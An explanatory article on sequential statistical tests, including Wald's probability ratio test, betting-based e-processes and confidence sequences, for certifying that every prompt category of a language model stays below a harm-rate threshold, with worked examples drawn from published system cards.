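# Sequential tests that certify every prompt category of a model below a harm threshold

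## What does it mean to certify every prompt category?

To test a language model's safety, evaluators send it a sample of prompts, many of them requests for help with something dangerous or illegal, and a person or program marks each response harmful or harmless. Evaluators sort the prompts into categories, such as self-harm, weapons and fraud, or the same requests in Hindi and in French, because a model that handles one kind of request well can fail on another. An evaluator may want to declare that harmful responses are rare in every category. Collecting and marking responses takes time and money, so the evaluator would also like to stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. Sequential tests are statistical methods that let the evaluator decide after each result whether to stop.

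A category is a sub-population of prompts, and its harm rate is the probability that a response to a prompt drawn from it is harmful. The threshold is the harm rate that no category may reach. The certificate is the verdict that every listed category has a harm rate below the threshold. With twelve categories and a threshold of 1%, the certificate means that the largest of the twelve harm rates is below 1% or, equivalently, that the smallest safe-response rate is above 99%.

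A harm rate depends on the test as well as on the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that changing the scoring rule or the sampling changes the rate even if the model stays the same. The effect can be large. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, reported in the model's *System Card* (2026), 99.30% of responses to single prompts about suicide and self-harm were harmless without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds). In longer conversations, where a simulated user pursued a scripted aim, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60%, give or take 14 points. That figure rose to 94% with the system prompt of Anthropic's chat product. So a certificate for "self-harm" means little unless the evaluator specifies the prompts, model configuration and judge it covers.

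### Why the average is not enough

The average harm rate across twelve categories can be below the threshold even when one category is far above it. Suppose the threshold is 1%, eleven categories have a harm rate of 0.1%, and the twelfth has a rate of 5%. The average is (11 × 0.1% + 5%) / 12, or about 0.5%, which is half the threshold.

Testing the pooled results does not help. With 100 prompts per category, the evaluator should expect about six harmful responses in 1,200, five of them from the bad category. If the pooled harm rate were really 1%, six or fewer would occur only 4.5% of the time, so the evaluator could conclude at the usual 5% significance level that the average is below 1%. That conclusion would be true, but users whose prompts fall in the twelfth category would still face a harm rate of about 5%.

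Weighting the categories by how often real users send such prompts can make matters worse. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, recommend multiplying a category's failure rate by its share of real traffic, to estimate how often the failure occurs in use. They put that share at 0.05% for self-harm, based on a collection of real chatbot conversations. Failing on every self-harm prompt would therefore add only 0.05 percentage points to a model's traffic-weighted average failure rate. That average is a reasonable measure of total exposure, but a certificate for every category is about how the model treats the people who do send such prompts.

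### Two errors and a test of fixed size

Statisticians treat this as a test of a hypothesis, a claim about the unknown harm rates that data can count against. To issue the certificate, the evaluator must reject the hypothesis that at least one category has a harm rate at or above the threshold. The evaluator therefore has to show that the model is safe in every category, and can't certify it with too little data.

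In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) look for failures by testing the opposite hypothesis, that a model meets a performance target in every sufficiently large subgroup. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the model misses the target in at least one subgroup, but a failure to reject it doesn't certify the model, because an audit of only ten prompts will often fail to reject it.

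An evaluator makes a false certification by issuing the certificate when at least one category is at or above the threshold, and a missed certification by withholding it when every category is below. The error level is the largest probability of false certification that the test allows, here 5%. The share of certified models that are unsafe can be higher than this, because it also depends on how many of the tested models are unsafe. If all of them were, every certificate would be false, however small the error level.

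The simplest test of a single category fixes the number of prompts in advance and tolerates no harmful response at all. If the category's harm rate is *p* and the prompts are independent draws, all *n* responses are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Among the rates that ought to fail, exactly 1% is the easiest to mistake for a safe one, so the evaluator only has to control that case:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

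The evaluator therefore needs 299 responses with none harmful. The probability of a clean run is just above 5% with 298 responses and falls to 4.95% with 299. A category with a harm rate of 5%, like the bad one above, would produce 299 harmless responses less than once in four million attempts. These calculations assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

The required number of prompts is inversely proportional to the threshold. Kaur gives 2,995 prompts for a threshold of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, and at some point a harm becomes too rare to certify this way. The same formula also gives an upper bound on the harm rate when none of the responses are harmful. At 95% confidence, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. For example, zero harmful responses in 520 prompts give an upper bound of 0.57%.

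The weakness of the zero-tolerance test is that it can fail to certify a model whose harm rates are well below the threshold. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% in all twelve categories, a tenth of the threshold, has a 74% chance of getting through the 299 prompts in any one category without a harmful response. Its chance of getting through all 3,588 prompts in the twelve categories is less than 3%, so the test would almost always fail to certify it.

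The evaluator can relax the rule by planning a larger sample and allowing one or two harmful responses. With 473 prompts, the evaluator can allow one harmful response at the same 5% error level, and the model's chance of passing a single category rises to 92%. Its chance of passing all twelve is still only about 36%. With a fixed plan, the evaluator must also choose a sample size before knowing whether the model's harm rate is far below the threshold, far above it or close to it.

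### What evaluators currently report

Most published evaluations report less data than such a test would need. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the proportion of passes and failures as their main or only measure, typically without a confidence interval. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

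Benchmark size is a separate problem. By Kaur's count, seven of eight well-known evaluation suites have at least the 299 prompts that a 1% threshold requires, but only across all their categories combined. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Split evenly over twelve categories, that would be about 43 each, and 43 prompts with no harmful responses are still compatible with a harm rate of almost 7%.

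Anthropic tests single harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, it reports an overall harmless rate of 94.67%, using grading it calls deliberately conservative. Child safety scored 99.90%, but the overall figure is an average, so at least one other area must have scored below 94.67%. Anthropic attributes most of the drop from its previous release to illegal substances.

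The self-harm result is closer to the running example. The harm rate was 0.70% with a margin of 0.34 points, so the top of the margin is 1.04%, just over the 1% threshold. The tables for single prompts give percentages and margins but no prompt counts. Anthropic gives a count for its new test of influence operations, which runs ten conversations on each of sixteen scenarios. Even if all 160 conversations were independent and none was harmful, they would bound the harm rate only at 1.9%. If every pairing of policy area and language counted as a category, there would be 112 categories, and testing each with 299 prompts would take 33,488 prompts.

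OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results by category, including six categories for users under 18. Its main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its earlier models had handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A 1% threshold would be much stricter on such prompts than on ordinary ones. The card also gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

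Both cards date from September 2026, and both companies have since published cards for newer models. OpenAI's is the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and the other is the Claude Fable 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Much of this reporting compares a model with its predecessors, which is statistically harder than certifying one model. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A suite too small for that comparison can still be large enough to certify a model.

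No sequential stopping rule turned up in Anthropic's account of its harmful-request tests or in OpenAI's account of its safe-completion tests.

### Why repeated looks break an ordinary test

In practice, evaluators look at results as they come in. According to Zhou and colleagues, practitioners often curate only 10 to 50 test cases and decide during the work what to test next and when to stop. For a single category, an ordinary p-value is the probability of seeing so few harmful responses if the harm rate were exactly at the threshold. An evaluator who computes it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, and certifies the category if it is below 5% will falsely certify at most 5% of the time. Computing it after each response and stopping once it falls below 5% can raise that error rate, because each check is another chance to certify falsely.

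A category with a harm rate of exactly 1% should fail, but repeated checking gives it several chances to pass. If no response has been harmful, the p-value first drops below 5% at prompt 299. This happens 4.95% of the time, which is nearly all of the 5% error allowance. If one of the first 299 responses was harmful, the evaluator continues, and the p-value drops below 5% at prompt 473 if no second harmful response appears. This second chance adds 2.6 percentage points to the probability of false certification. A third chance comes at prompt 628, for runs with exactly two harmful responses, and adds another 1.8. After three chances the probability is 9.3%, nearly double what the evaluator would report, and it rises further if the evaluator keeps testing.

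Zhou and colleagues note that a test with continuous peeking at the p-value is guaranteed to reject a true hypothesis eventually if it can run indefinitely. The running harm rate settles towards 1% as prompts accumulate, but the p-value depends on how far the rate is from 1% relative to the expected random error, which also shrinks. The fluctuations do not shrink relative to that error, so one eventually crosses any fixed threshold, and an evaluator who is waiting for this stops the test then.

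A valid sequential test must divide its 5% allowance for wrong certificates among all the points at which it might certify a category. If a test certifies after *n* clean responses, it will wrongly certify a category with a true harm rate of 1% at least 0.99^*n* of the time, so no stopping rule can certify a category at these settings with fewer than 299 prompts. Certifying after 299 clean responses uses almost all of the 5%, leaving little for certifying a model that produces one harmful response early and then hundreds of harmless ones. To give that model a reasonable chance of being certified, the test must require a longer clean run from models with no harmful responses.

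## How does Wald's sequential probability ratio test judge one category?

The standard way to keep testing a model after an early harmful response, while keeping the 5% error level, is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed and published in two 1945 papers. It is the basic tool of sequential analysis, which Medlin, Dennis and colleagues, in a literature review for the US Department of Defense, trace to ballistics tests in the Second World War. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* was written for statisticians. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald explained that the user has to supply two values of some quantity, such as the percentage of cases with a given characteristic, and the risk of a wrong decision that the user will accept at each value.

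### Two candidate rates and a running ratio

The test compares two possible harm rates for the category. One is the threshold, 1%, and the other is a rate low enough that the evaluator would want to certify it, here 0.1%. After each response, the evaluator divides the probability of that response at a 0.1% harm rate by its probability at 1%.

A harmless response has probability 0.999 at the lower rate and 0.99 at the higher, so it counts slightly in the model's favour, by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A harmful response has probability 0.001 at the lower rate and 0.01 at the higher, a factor of 0.1. The evaluator starts at 1 and multiplies by the matching factor each time. After *n* independent responses, of which *k* were harmful, the result is

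ratio = (0.999/0.99)^(*n* − *k*) × 0.1^*k*.

The evaluator certifies the category when the likelihood ratio reaches an upper boundary, stops without certifying it when the ratio falls to a lower boundary, and otherwise sends another prompt.

Suppose the upper boundary is 20. If every response is harmless, the ratio reaches 20 when *n* is at least ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331.03, so the evaluator certifies the category after 332 responses, 33 more than in the fixed zero-tolerance test. Each harmful response divides the ratio by ten, and the evaluator needs about 254 more harmless responses to offset it. Certification therefore takes 586 harmless responses in all if there is one harmful response, and 840 if there are two.

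A lower boundary lets the evaluator stop testing a bad category. If the evaluator also accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a category whose rate is 0.1%, a lower boundary of 0.05 is enough. A single harmful response can't end the test, because the ratio starts at 1 and one harmful response lowers it only to 0.1. A second ends the test if it arrives by response 179 (or 185 with the slightly higher lower boundary that Wald recommended). After that, harmless responses have raised the ratio enough that two harmful responses don't end the test, but a third by response 435 does.

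### Where the boundaries come from

The upper boundary of 20 is 1 divided by the error level. Any sequence of responses that ends in a certificate has a ratio of at least 20, so it is at least 20 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 1%. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences shows that the chance of certifying is also at least 20 times as large at 0.1% as at 1%. No probability exceeds 1, so the chance of certifying at 1% is at most 1/20. This bound doesn't depend on the number of responses, so it holds even if the evaluator checks the ratio after every one.

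The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give this proof in a slightly sharper form. Write α for the probability of certifying when the rate is 1%, β for the probability of not certifying when it is 0.1%, *B* for the upper boundary and *A* for the lower one. Then

α ≤ (1 − β)/*B* and β ≤ (1 − α)*A*.

If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities. Solving them gives the boundaries Wald recommended, *B* = (1 − β)/α and *A* = β/(1 − α). With both error rates set at 5%, *B* is 19 and *A* is about 0.053.

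In practice the ratio usually jumps past a boundary, which statisticians call overshoot, and Wald's boundaries then no longer guarantee that both error rates stay within their targets. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, note that these boundaries only keep the two error rates below α/(1 − β) and β/(1 − α), which is 5.26% each in the example, and their sum below α + β. At least one error rate is therefore within its target, but the more important one may not be. They also note that two R packages use these approximate boundaries.

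In the harm example, a harmful response cuts the ratio to a tenth, so the ratio often ends far below the lower boundary. As a result, the evaluator wrongly rejects a category with a 0.1% harm rate only about 2.4% of the time, less than half the permitted 5%. But the upper boundary of 19 was calculated on the assumption that wrong rejections would use the full 5%. With fewer of them, certificates become more likely, and false certification rises to about 5.1%. The excess is small, but an evaluator who has promised 5% has no reason to accept it, because the boundaries 1/α and β keep both errors within their limits.

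With the upper boundary at 20, the evaluator can also drop the lower boundary or move it during the test. Giving up early can only remove certificates, so it never makes false certification more likely. The evaluator doesn't have this freedom with an upper boundary of 19, because continuing past the lower boundary could then lead to false certification up to 1/19 of the time, or 5.3%.

Fischer and Ramdas also propose a correction for overshoot, which enlarges the multiplying factors as far as the error level permits. In their simulations with normally distributed data, it reduced the number of observations by 3.4% to 11.8% when the test had only an upper boundary. The reduction would be slight here because a harmless response raises the ratio by 0.9%, which is the most by which the ratio can pass 20. A test with only the upper boundary therefore already has an error probability between 4.95%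 and the permitted 5%.

The calculation so far assumes a harm rate of exactly 1%, but the certificate must also rule out every higher rate. At a true rate of *p*, the next response multiplies the ratio by an average of (1 − *p*) × 0.999/0.99 + *p* × 0.1. This is exactly 1 when *p* is 1% and smaller when *p* is higher, so a worse category has less chance of reaching 20. Yes-or-no data satisfy the general condition given by Fischer and Ramdas, that the ratio for a single observation always moves in the same direction as the observation.

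### How many responses the test takes

The length of the test is random, but its average follows from Wald's identity. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so a harmless response adds ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 0.00905 to the total and a harmful one subtracts ln 10 ≈ 2.303. The identity is that the average total at the end of the test equals the average number of responses times the average change per response, provided the average number of responses is finite.

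If the true harm rate is 0.1%, the average step is

0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303 ≈ 0.00674.

With only an upper boundary, the test ends when the total reaches ln 20 ≈ 2.996, with negligible overshoot. The average length is 2.996 / 0.00674, or about 445 responses. The most likely outcome, at about 72%, is that the test ends after 332 responses with none harmful. The other runs are longer, which raises the average. Adding a lower boundary of 0.05 reduces the average to about 420, partly because the evaluator wrongly gives up on about 2% of such categories.

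At a true harm rate of 1%, the steps average −0.0141, so the ratio drifts down and the two-boundary test lasts about 250 responses. For a category at 5%, like the bad one in the earlier example, the test usually ends at the second harmful response, after 40 responses on average.

The smallest test with a fixed number of prompts that also keeps both error rates within 5% uses 628 prompts and allows up to two harmful responses. The sequential test needs about a third fewer prompts if the true rate of harmful responses is 0.1%, and 60% fewer if it is 1%.

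These savings agree with theory. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, studied an idealised test in which evidence accumulates continuously, the limiting case of tests on long series of independent observations. When the two permitted errors are equal, the average saving at the two hypothesised values lies between 36% and 75%, and it is 51% when both errors are 5%. Stricter tests save more, but the saving approaches 75% so slowly that reaching 70% requires an error probability of about two in ten million. If the permitted errors differ, the saving at the less favourable of the two values can shrink to almost nothing.

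### What the optimality theorem proves

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any other test whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average at both chosen rates, 0.1% and 1%. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong because it rules out making a test faster at one rate by letting it be slower at the other.

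The theorem uses the test's actual error rates rather than the evaluator's targets. With boundaries of 20 and 0.05, the actual rates are about 4.9% for false certification and 2.3% for missed certification at a harm rate of 0.1%. A test with the full 5% rate for both errors could be somewhat shorter without contradicting the theorem.

Fischer and Ramdas cite a matching result for the test with only an upper boundary. No test that falsely certifies no more often takes fewer responses on average to certify a category at 0.1%. So any method that is sure to certify such a category eventually, and makes no more errors at the threshold, needs at least 445 responses on average.

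People still use the theorem to justify the test for AI systems. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether a changed AI agent has become worse, restates it for pass rates, again at two exact values. The theorem doesn't cover a category with a harm rate of 0.3% or 0.5%, and there is no reason to expect a real category's rate to equal either value the evaluator picked.

### Between the two rates

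At a true harm rate of *p*, the average step on the logarithmic scale is (1 − *p*) × 0.00905 − *p* × 2.303. Setting this to zero gives the break-even rate:

*p* = 0.00905 / (0.00905 + 2.303) ≈ 0.39%.

The likelihood ratio tends to rise when a category's harm rate is below 0.39% and fall when it is above. A category with a harm rate of 0.5% is well below the 1% threshold and should be certified, but its ratio tends to fall. With boundaries of 20 and 0.05, the evaluator certifies it only 37% of the time and calls it unsafe the other 63%.

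| True harm rate | Chance of certifying | Average number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 420 |
| 0.39% | 56% | 550 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 500 |
| 1% | 5% | 250 |
| 5% | almost 0 | 40 |

Removing the lower boundary does not solve this problem. The evaluator would certify a category with a 0.5% harm rate about 51% of the time, because of lucky early runs, and would otherwise test forever. But if the harm rate is below the break-even rate, a test with only an upper boundary is sure to end in a certificate.

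Statisticians call the range between the two chosen rates the indifference region, because Wald's test limits the risk of error at each of the two rates and the user accepts either decision in between. This suits a safety certificate less well than it may suit a buyer inspecting a shipment, who loses little by accepting or returning goods of middling quality. Everywhere in the region the harm rate is below 1%, so a certificate is correct and an unsafe verdict is wrong. The error level for false certification still holds, but the evaluator has no control over missed certifications when the harm rate is between 0.1% and 1%. Reaching the lower boundary is therefore a reason to stop testing a category, but only weak evidence that its harm rate is 1% or more.

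The sequential test takes longest, on average, when the true rate lies between the two rates being tested. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time, with both error rates limited to 5%. A fixed test needs 280 flips. In 10,000 simulated runs, the sequential test averaged about 138 flips for the fair coin and 139 for the biased one. When the true chance of heads was 55%, the average rose to 234.5 flips, and the verdicts were split almost evenly, with 52% of runs ending in favour of bias.

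The coin test was still shorter on average than the fixed one, but this isn't guaranteed. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (2026) notes that the average length can significantly exceed that of a fixed test with the same error rates when the true value matches neither hypothesis. The length of any single run also has no upper limit. In the harm example, nearly a quarter of runs at the break-even rate would still be going after 690 responses. Wald's identity can't give the average length at that rate, because the average step is zero and so both sides of the equation are zero. Wald's first limits on the average length were of little practical value near the break-even rate, and he derived tighter ones in *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*.

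In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss posed a different problem, minimizing a test's average length at the true rate where that average is longest. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021) treats it for yes-or-no data, for which Weiss warned in 1962 that even the simplest case "requires heavy computing". Computers can now handle it, but the gain may be modest. For rates of 30% and 50%, with errors of about 5%, *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) reports a worst-case average of 45.2 observations for this kind of test, against 50.8 for Wald's test with carefully set boundaries and 56.9 with his approximate ones. The shorter worst case comes with some loss of speed at the two chosen rates, which must still be chosen in advance.

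### Choosing the lower rate

The evaluator can move the lower rate closer to the threshold, for example from 0.1% to 0.5%. A harmful response then only halves the ratio, and the break-even rate rises to 0.72%. A category at 0.5% is now sure to reach the upper boundary and be certified eventually, after about 1,940 responses on average. But a harmless response also raises the ratio by less, so a category with no harmful responses needs 595 responses to be certified instead of 332. A category at 0.1% now takes 690 responses on average instead of 445.

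Reducing the lower rate has the opposite effect. If the evaluator sets it at zero, each harmless response multiplies the ratio by 1/0.99, and a single harmful response makes the ratio zero permanently. If every response is harmless, the ratio reaches 20 after 299 responses. The zero-tolerance test is therefore Wald's test with the lower rate set at zero.

Other audits of AI systems require the same choice. In the simplest method of Zhou and colleagues, which uses Wald's ratio to look for failures, the user must fix in advance how far the alternative lies below the performance target. A poor guess makes the test less likely to reach a verdict and increases the number of prompts it needs, but the error level still holds because the proof of the 1/α boundary works for any lower rate. The evaluator can avoid guessing only by using a test that adapts its bets to the unknown rate as responses come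 in.

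## How can a test stay valid whenever the evaluator stops?

An evaluator can read Wald's likelihood ratio as the money of a gambler who bets that the next response will be harmless. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach testing by betting. The evaluator sets up a game in which no strategy can expect to make money if the hypothesis is true, so a large gain is evidence against the hypothesis. This explains why the 5% guarantee holds whenever the evaluator stops, even if the evaluator changes the bets during the test.

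### The game

The evaluator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that the category's harm rate is at least 1%. Before each response, the evaluator decides what share of the money to stake on "harmless". A stake of 99 wins 1 if the response is harmless and is lost if it is harmful, which is a fair bet if the harm rate is exactly 1%. If the rate is higher, the bet loses money on average.

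Staking 90% of the money each time reproduces the test from the previous section. A harmless response multiplies the money by 1 + 0.9/99, or about 1.009, and a harmful one multiplies it by 0.1. Each response changes the likelihood ratio of a 0.1% harm rate to a 1% harm rate by the same factors. In general, betting on an alternative harm rate *p*₁ below the threshold γ means staking a share 1 − *p*₁/γ of the money.

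The evaluator's wealth is the money they hold at any point. It is a supermartingale if its expected value after the next response, given everything so far, is never more than its present value. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the evaluator stops. Any supermartingale that starts at 1 and can't go negative is an e-process. The converse doesn't hold, because an e-process can also be the smallest wealth from several games played side by side, each against a different version of the hypothesis, though one game is enough for a single category.

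### Ville's inequality

The rule for stopping comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. If the hypothesis is true, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The proof is short. Suppose the evaluator stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or after *n* responses if that comes first. Money that is not at stake keeps its value, so this is just another strategy in the same game, and its expected final wealth is at most 1. In every run that reaches 1/α the final wealth is at least 1/α, and in all other runs it is at least zero. Therefore

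1 ≥ expected final wealth ≥ (1/α) × P(wealth reaches 1/α within *n* responses).

Multiplying by α gives the inequality for *n* responses. The bound is the same for every *n*, so it also holds with no limit on the number of responses. With an error level of 5%, the boundary is 20, as in Wald's test, but it now covers every betting strategy the game allows.

The test stays valid whatever the evaluator's reason for stopping, including a deadline, an empty budget or a promising result. The evaluator can also hand an unfinished test to a second team. For example, after 178 harmless responses at the 90% stake, the wealth is just over 5. The second team can start with that wealth and certify the category once its own bets have multiplied it by 4. Ramdas and Wang prove that the combined record is still an e-process, even if the second team designs its bets after seeing the first team's results.

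The evaluator can't report the highest wealth so far as the current wealth. If the wealth rose to 15 and then fell to 3, the measure of evidence is 3. The running maximum is not an e-process, because its expected value can exceed 1 even when the hypothesis is true. But by Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 15 is at most 1/15. For the same reason, a certificate issued at 20 keeps its error guarantee even if later bets reduce the wealth, although a collapse during further testing is a good reason to recheck the result.

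### What the guarantee needs

Let *r* be the probability that the next response is harmful, given all the earlier ones. The average factor by which the next bet multiplies the wealth is

(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − γ) + *r* *p*₁/γ = 1 + (*r* − γ)(*p*₁ − γ)/(γ(1 − γ)).

Since *p*₁ is below γ, this is at most 1 whenever *r* is at least γ. With the 90% stake and *r* at 5%, the evaluator loses about 3.6% of the wealth per response on average.

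The responses therefore don't have to be independent. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 2% of the time after a harmless one and 10% of the time after a harmful one. Its harmful responses cluster, but *r* is always above the 1% threshold, so the chance of a false certificate is still at most 5%. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) likewise assumes only that each observation has the same mean given the past. The condition fails if an unsafe category sometimes has an *r* below the threshold, which can happen with the dependent prompts that a later section discusses.

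The evaluator may also choose each *p*₁ based on earlier responses, provided the choice comes before the response it applies to. This makes adaptive bets possible.

The same game works for graded scores. If the judge rates each response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible), the evaluator can multiply the wealth by 1 − *c*(score − γ), where *c* is any positive number small enough that this factor is never negative. The factor's conditional mean is 1 − *c*(*r* − γ), where *r* is now the expected score, so it is still at most 1 when *r* is at least γ. The certificate would then limit average severity, so a category with many mildly harmful responses could still be certified.

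### Three ways to choose the bets

The simplest choice is a fixed alternative harm rate, as in Wald's test. An alternative of 0.1% loses no efficiency if the category's true harm rate is 0.1%, but the evaluator may never certify a category whose rate is between 0.39% and 1%.

A mixture avoids relying on one guess. The evaluator divides the initial unit among several bets, lets each part grow or shrink separately, and adds them up. Since each part is a fair or unfavourable game under the hypothesis, so is the total. A bet that starts with half the money can lag behind the same bet with all of it by at most a factor of two. Half on 0.1% and half on 0.5%, for example, is sure to certify any category with a steady harm rate below 0.72%, the break-even rate of the second bet. The evaluator can also spread the unit evenly over all alternatives between 0 and γ. After *n* responses with *k* harmful,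 the wealth is then

(1/γ) ∫₀^γ (*p*/γ)^*k* ((1 − *p*)/(1 − γ))^(*n* − *k*) d*p*.

The third choice is a plug-in estimate, which sets each new bet from the harm rate observed so far. The raw proportion of harmful responses is zero until the first harmful response, so an evaluator using it would stake everything on each bet until then, as in the zero-tolerance test. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and recommend smoothing the estimate. One way is to start as if the evaluator had already seen half a harmful response in 500. The estimate after *n* responses, *k* of them harmful, is then (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 500). It starts at 0.1%, and the evaluator doesn't bet while the estimate is 1% or higher.

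The table shows how many responses are needed in total to certify a category at a 1% threshold, depending on how many were harmful. The last column gives the approximate average number needed when the true harm rate is 0.1%.

| Bets | None harmful | One | Two | Three | Average at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1% | 332 | 587 | 842 | 1,098 | 445 |
| Half at 0.1%, half at 0.5% | 387 | 626 | 852 | 1,061 | 503 |
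| Even spread from 0 to 1% | 449 | 683 | 882 | 1,065 | 574 |
| Plug-in starting at 0.1% | 323 | 653 | 906 | 1,131 | 457 |

The even spread needs many responses when the model is very safe, because much of the money starts on alternatives close to 1%, where it grows slowly. By the third harmful response, however, the even spread needs fewer responses than the fixed bet. The plug-in is faster than the fixed bet in a run with no harmful responses, since its estimate falls and its stakes rise, but the first harmful response sets it back by 330 responses, compared with 255 for the fixed bet. On average, the plug-in needs only about 12 responses more than the minimum of 445 for any test that is sure to certify such a category.

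In exchange for that small loss, the plug-in is sure to certify any category whose harm rate stays constant below 1%, and so is the even spread. *Power-one sequential tests for P against P^c* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) gives general conditions under which one test can do this for every alternative at once, and yes-or-no data with a threshold meet them. The paper also proves that if a certificate had to include a rate of exactly 1% but exclude every higher rate, no test with a 5% error level could certify a category at exactly 1% more than 5% of the time, because rates just above 1% produce almost the same data.

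The starting guess still affects how many responses the test needs. With yes-or-no data, the plug-in gives the same wealth as a mixture weighted by a Beta distribution, a standard family of weights on rates between 0 and 1, as long as the estimate stays below the threshold. The usual Beta weights set both parameters to one half. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) attributes this choice to minimax optimality, meaning that it limits the worst loss across all possible rates. But a safety evaluator cares little about how well the test performs at a harm rate of 50%. With these weights, certifying a category at 1% takes 680 clean responses, more than twice as many as with the version that starts at 0.1%.

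The methods also differ if the harm rate changes during the test. Suppose *r* is sometimes below 1% but its average so far is at least 1%. With a fixed bet, the product of the average factors 1 − *c*(*r* − γ) is then at most 1, because nonnegative numbers with an average of at most 1 can't have a product above 1. So the chance of ever certifying while the average is at least 1% is still at most 5%. The same is true of a mixture of fixed bets if all its alternatives are below the threshold. A plug-in lacks this guarantee because it may bet more while *r* is low and less while it is high. An evaluator who doubts that the rate is steady therefore has a reason to choose a mixture over a plug-in.

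### From tests to confidence sequences

A certificate gives only a yes-or-no result, but the evaluator may also want to report how low the harm rate could be. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every response, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its 95% guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as having "for all *t*" inside the probability statement.

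To build a confidence sequence, the evaluator uses the same responses to play a separate betting game against every candidate rate *m*, with odds that are fair if the true rate is *m*. The evaluator rejects a candidate once the wealth in its game reaches 20, and the interval consists of the candidates that remain. Although there are infinitely many games, no correction for multiple tests is needed, because the sequence is wrong only if the evaluator rejects the true rate, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 5%.

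With the plug-in bets, the test certifies the category at a 1% threshold exactly when the upper end of the interval falls below 1%. The sequence also lets the evaluator choose a threshold after seeing the results. After 1,000 responses, one of them harmful, the upper end is 0.65%, so the evaluator can report a harm rate below 0.7% without having planned to test that figure. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that the coverage holds even at a time chosen in hindsight.

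The choice of method matters much more here than the choice of bets did. Howard and colleagues give a formula that works for any observations between 0 and 1. They call it a stitched bound, because it joins together bounds that are each tight over a different range of sample sizes. At 95% confidence, its one-sided version puts the upper limit at

observed rate + 0.85 √((ln ln(2*n*) + 0.72 ln(5.2/0.05))/*n*).

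The next table compares this with the plug-in sequence and with the exact upper limit for a fixed-size sample, when 0.1% of the responses were harmful.

| Responses | Harmful | Exact limit, one look | Plug-in sequence | Stitched bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.47% | 0.65% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.17% | 0.23% | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.12% | 0.14% | 0.75% |

If no responses are harmful, the stitched bound needs about 41,700 responses to fall below 1%, while the plug-in sequence needs 323. This comparison even favours the stitched bound slightly, because the plug-in sequence also provides a lower limit.

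Most of the extra responses are needed because the stitched bound extends Hoeffding's inequality, not because of repeated looks. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that observations between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25, while responses with a harm rate of 0.1% have a variance of about 0.001. Even for a single look, it takes 14,979 clean responses to bring Hoeffding's upper bound on the harm rate below 1%, compared with 299 for the exact calculation. Howard and colleagues recommend the stitched bound only when a simple formula is vital, and they also provide mixtures designed for yes-or-no data.

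*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies such a bound to language models. Its procedure repeatedly samples answers to one question and tests whether the rate of invalid answers is within a set limit. It returns "feasible", "infeasible" or, if the sampling budget runs out first, "undecided". The Hoeffding formula it uses is narrower than the stitched bound the paper cites, and too narrow to hold at every sample size, because at a true rate of exactly 50% the observed rate is certain to fall outside it eventually. At low rates, Hoeffding's inequality is loose enough to more than offset this, but establishing a rate below 1% with the formula would take about 32,300 answers, all of them valid.

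### The price of unlimited looks

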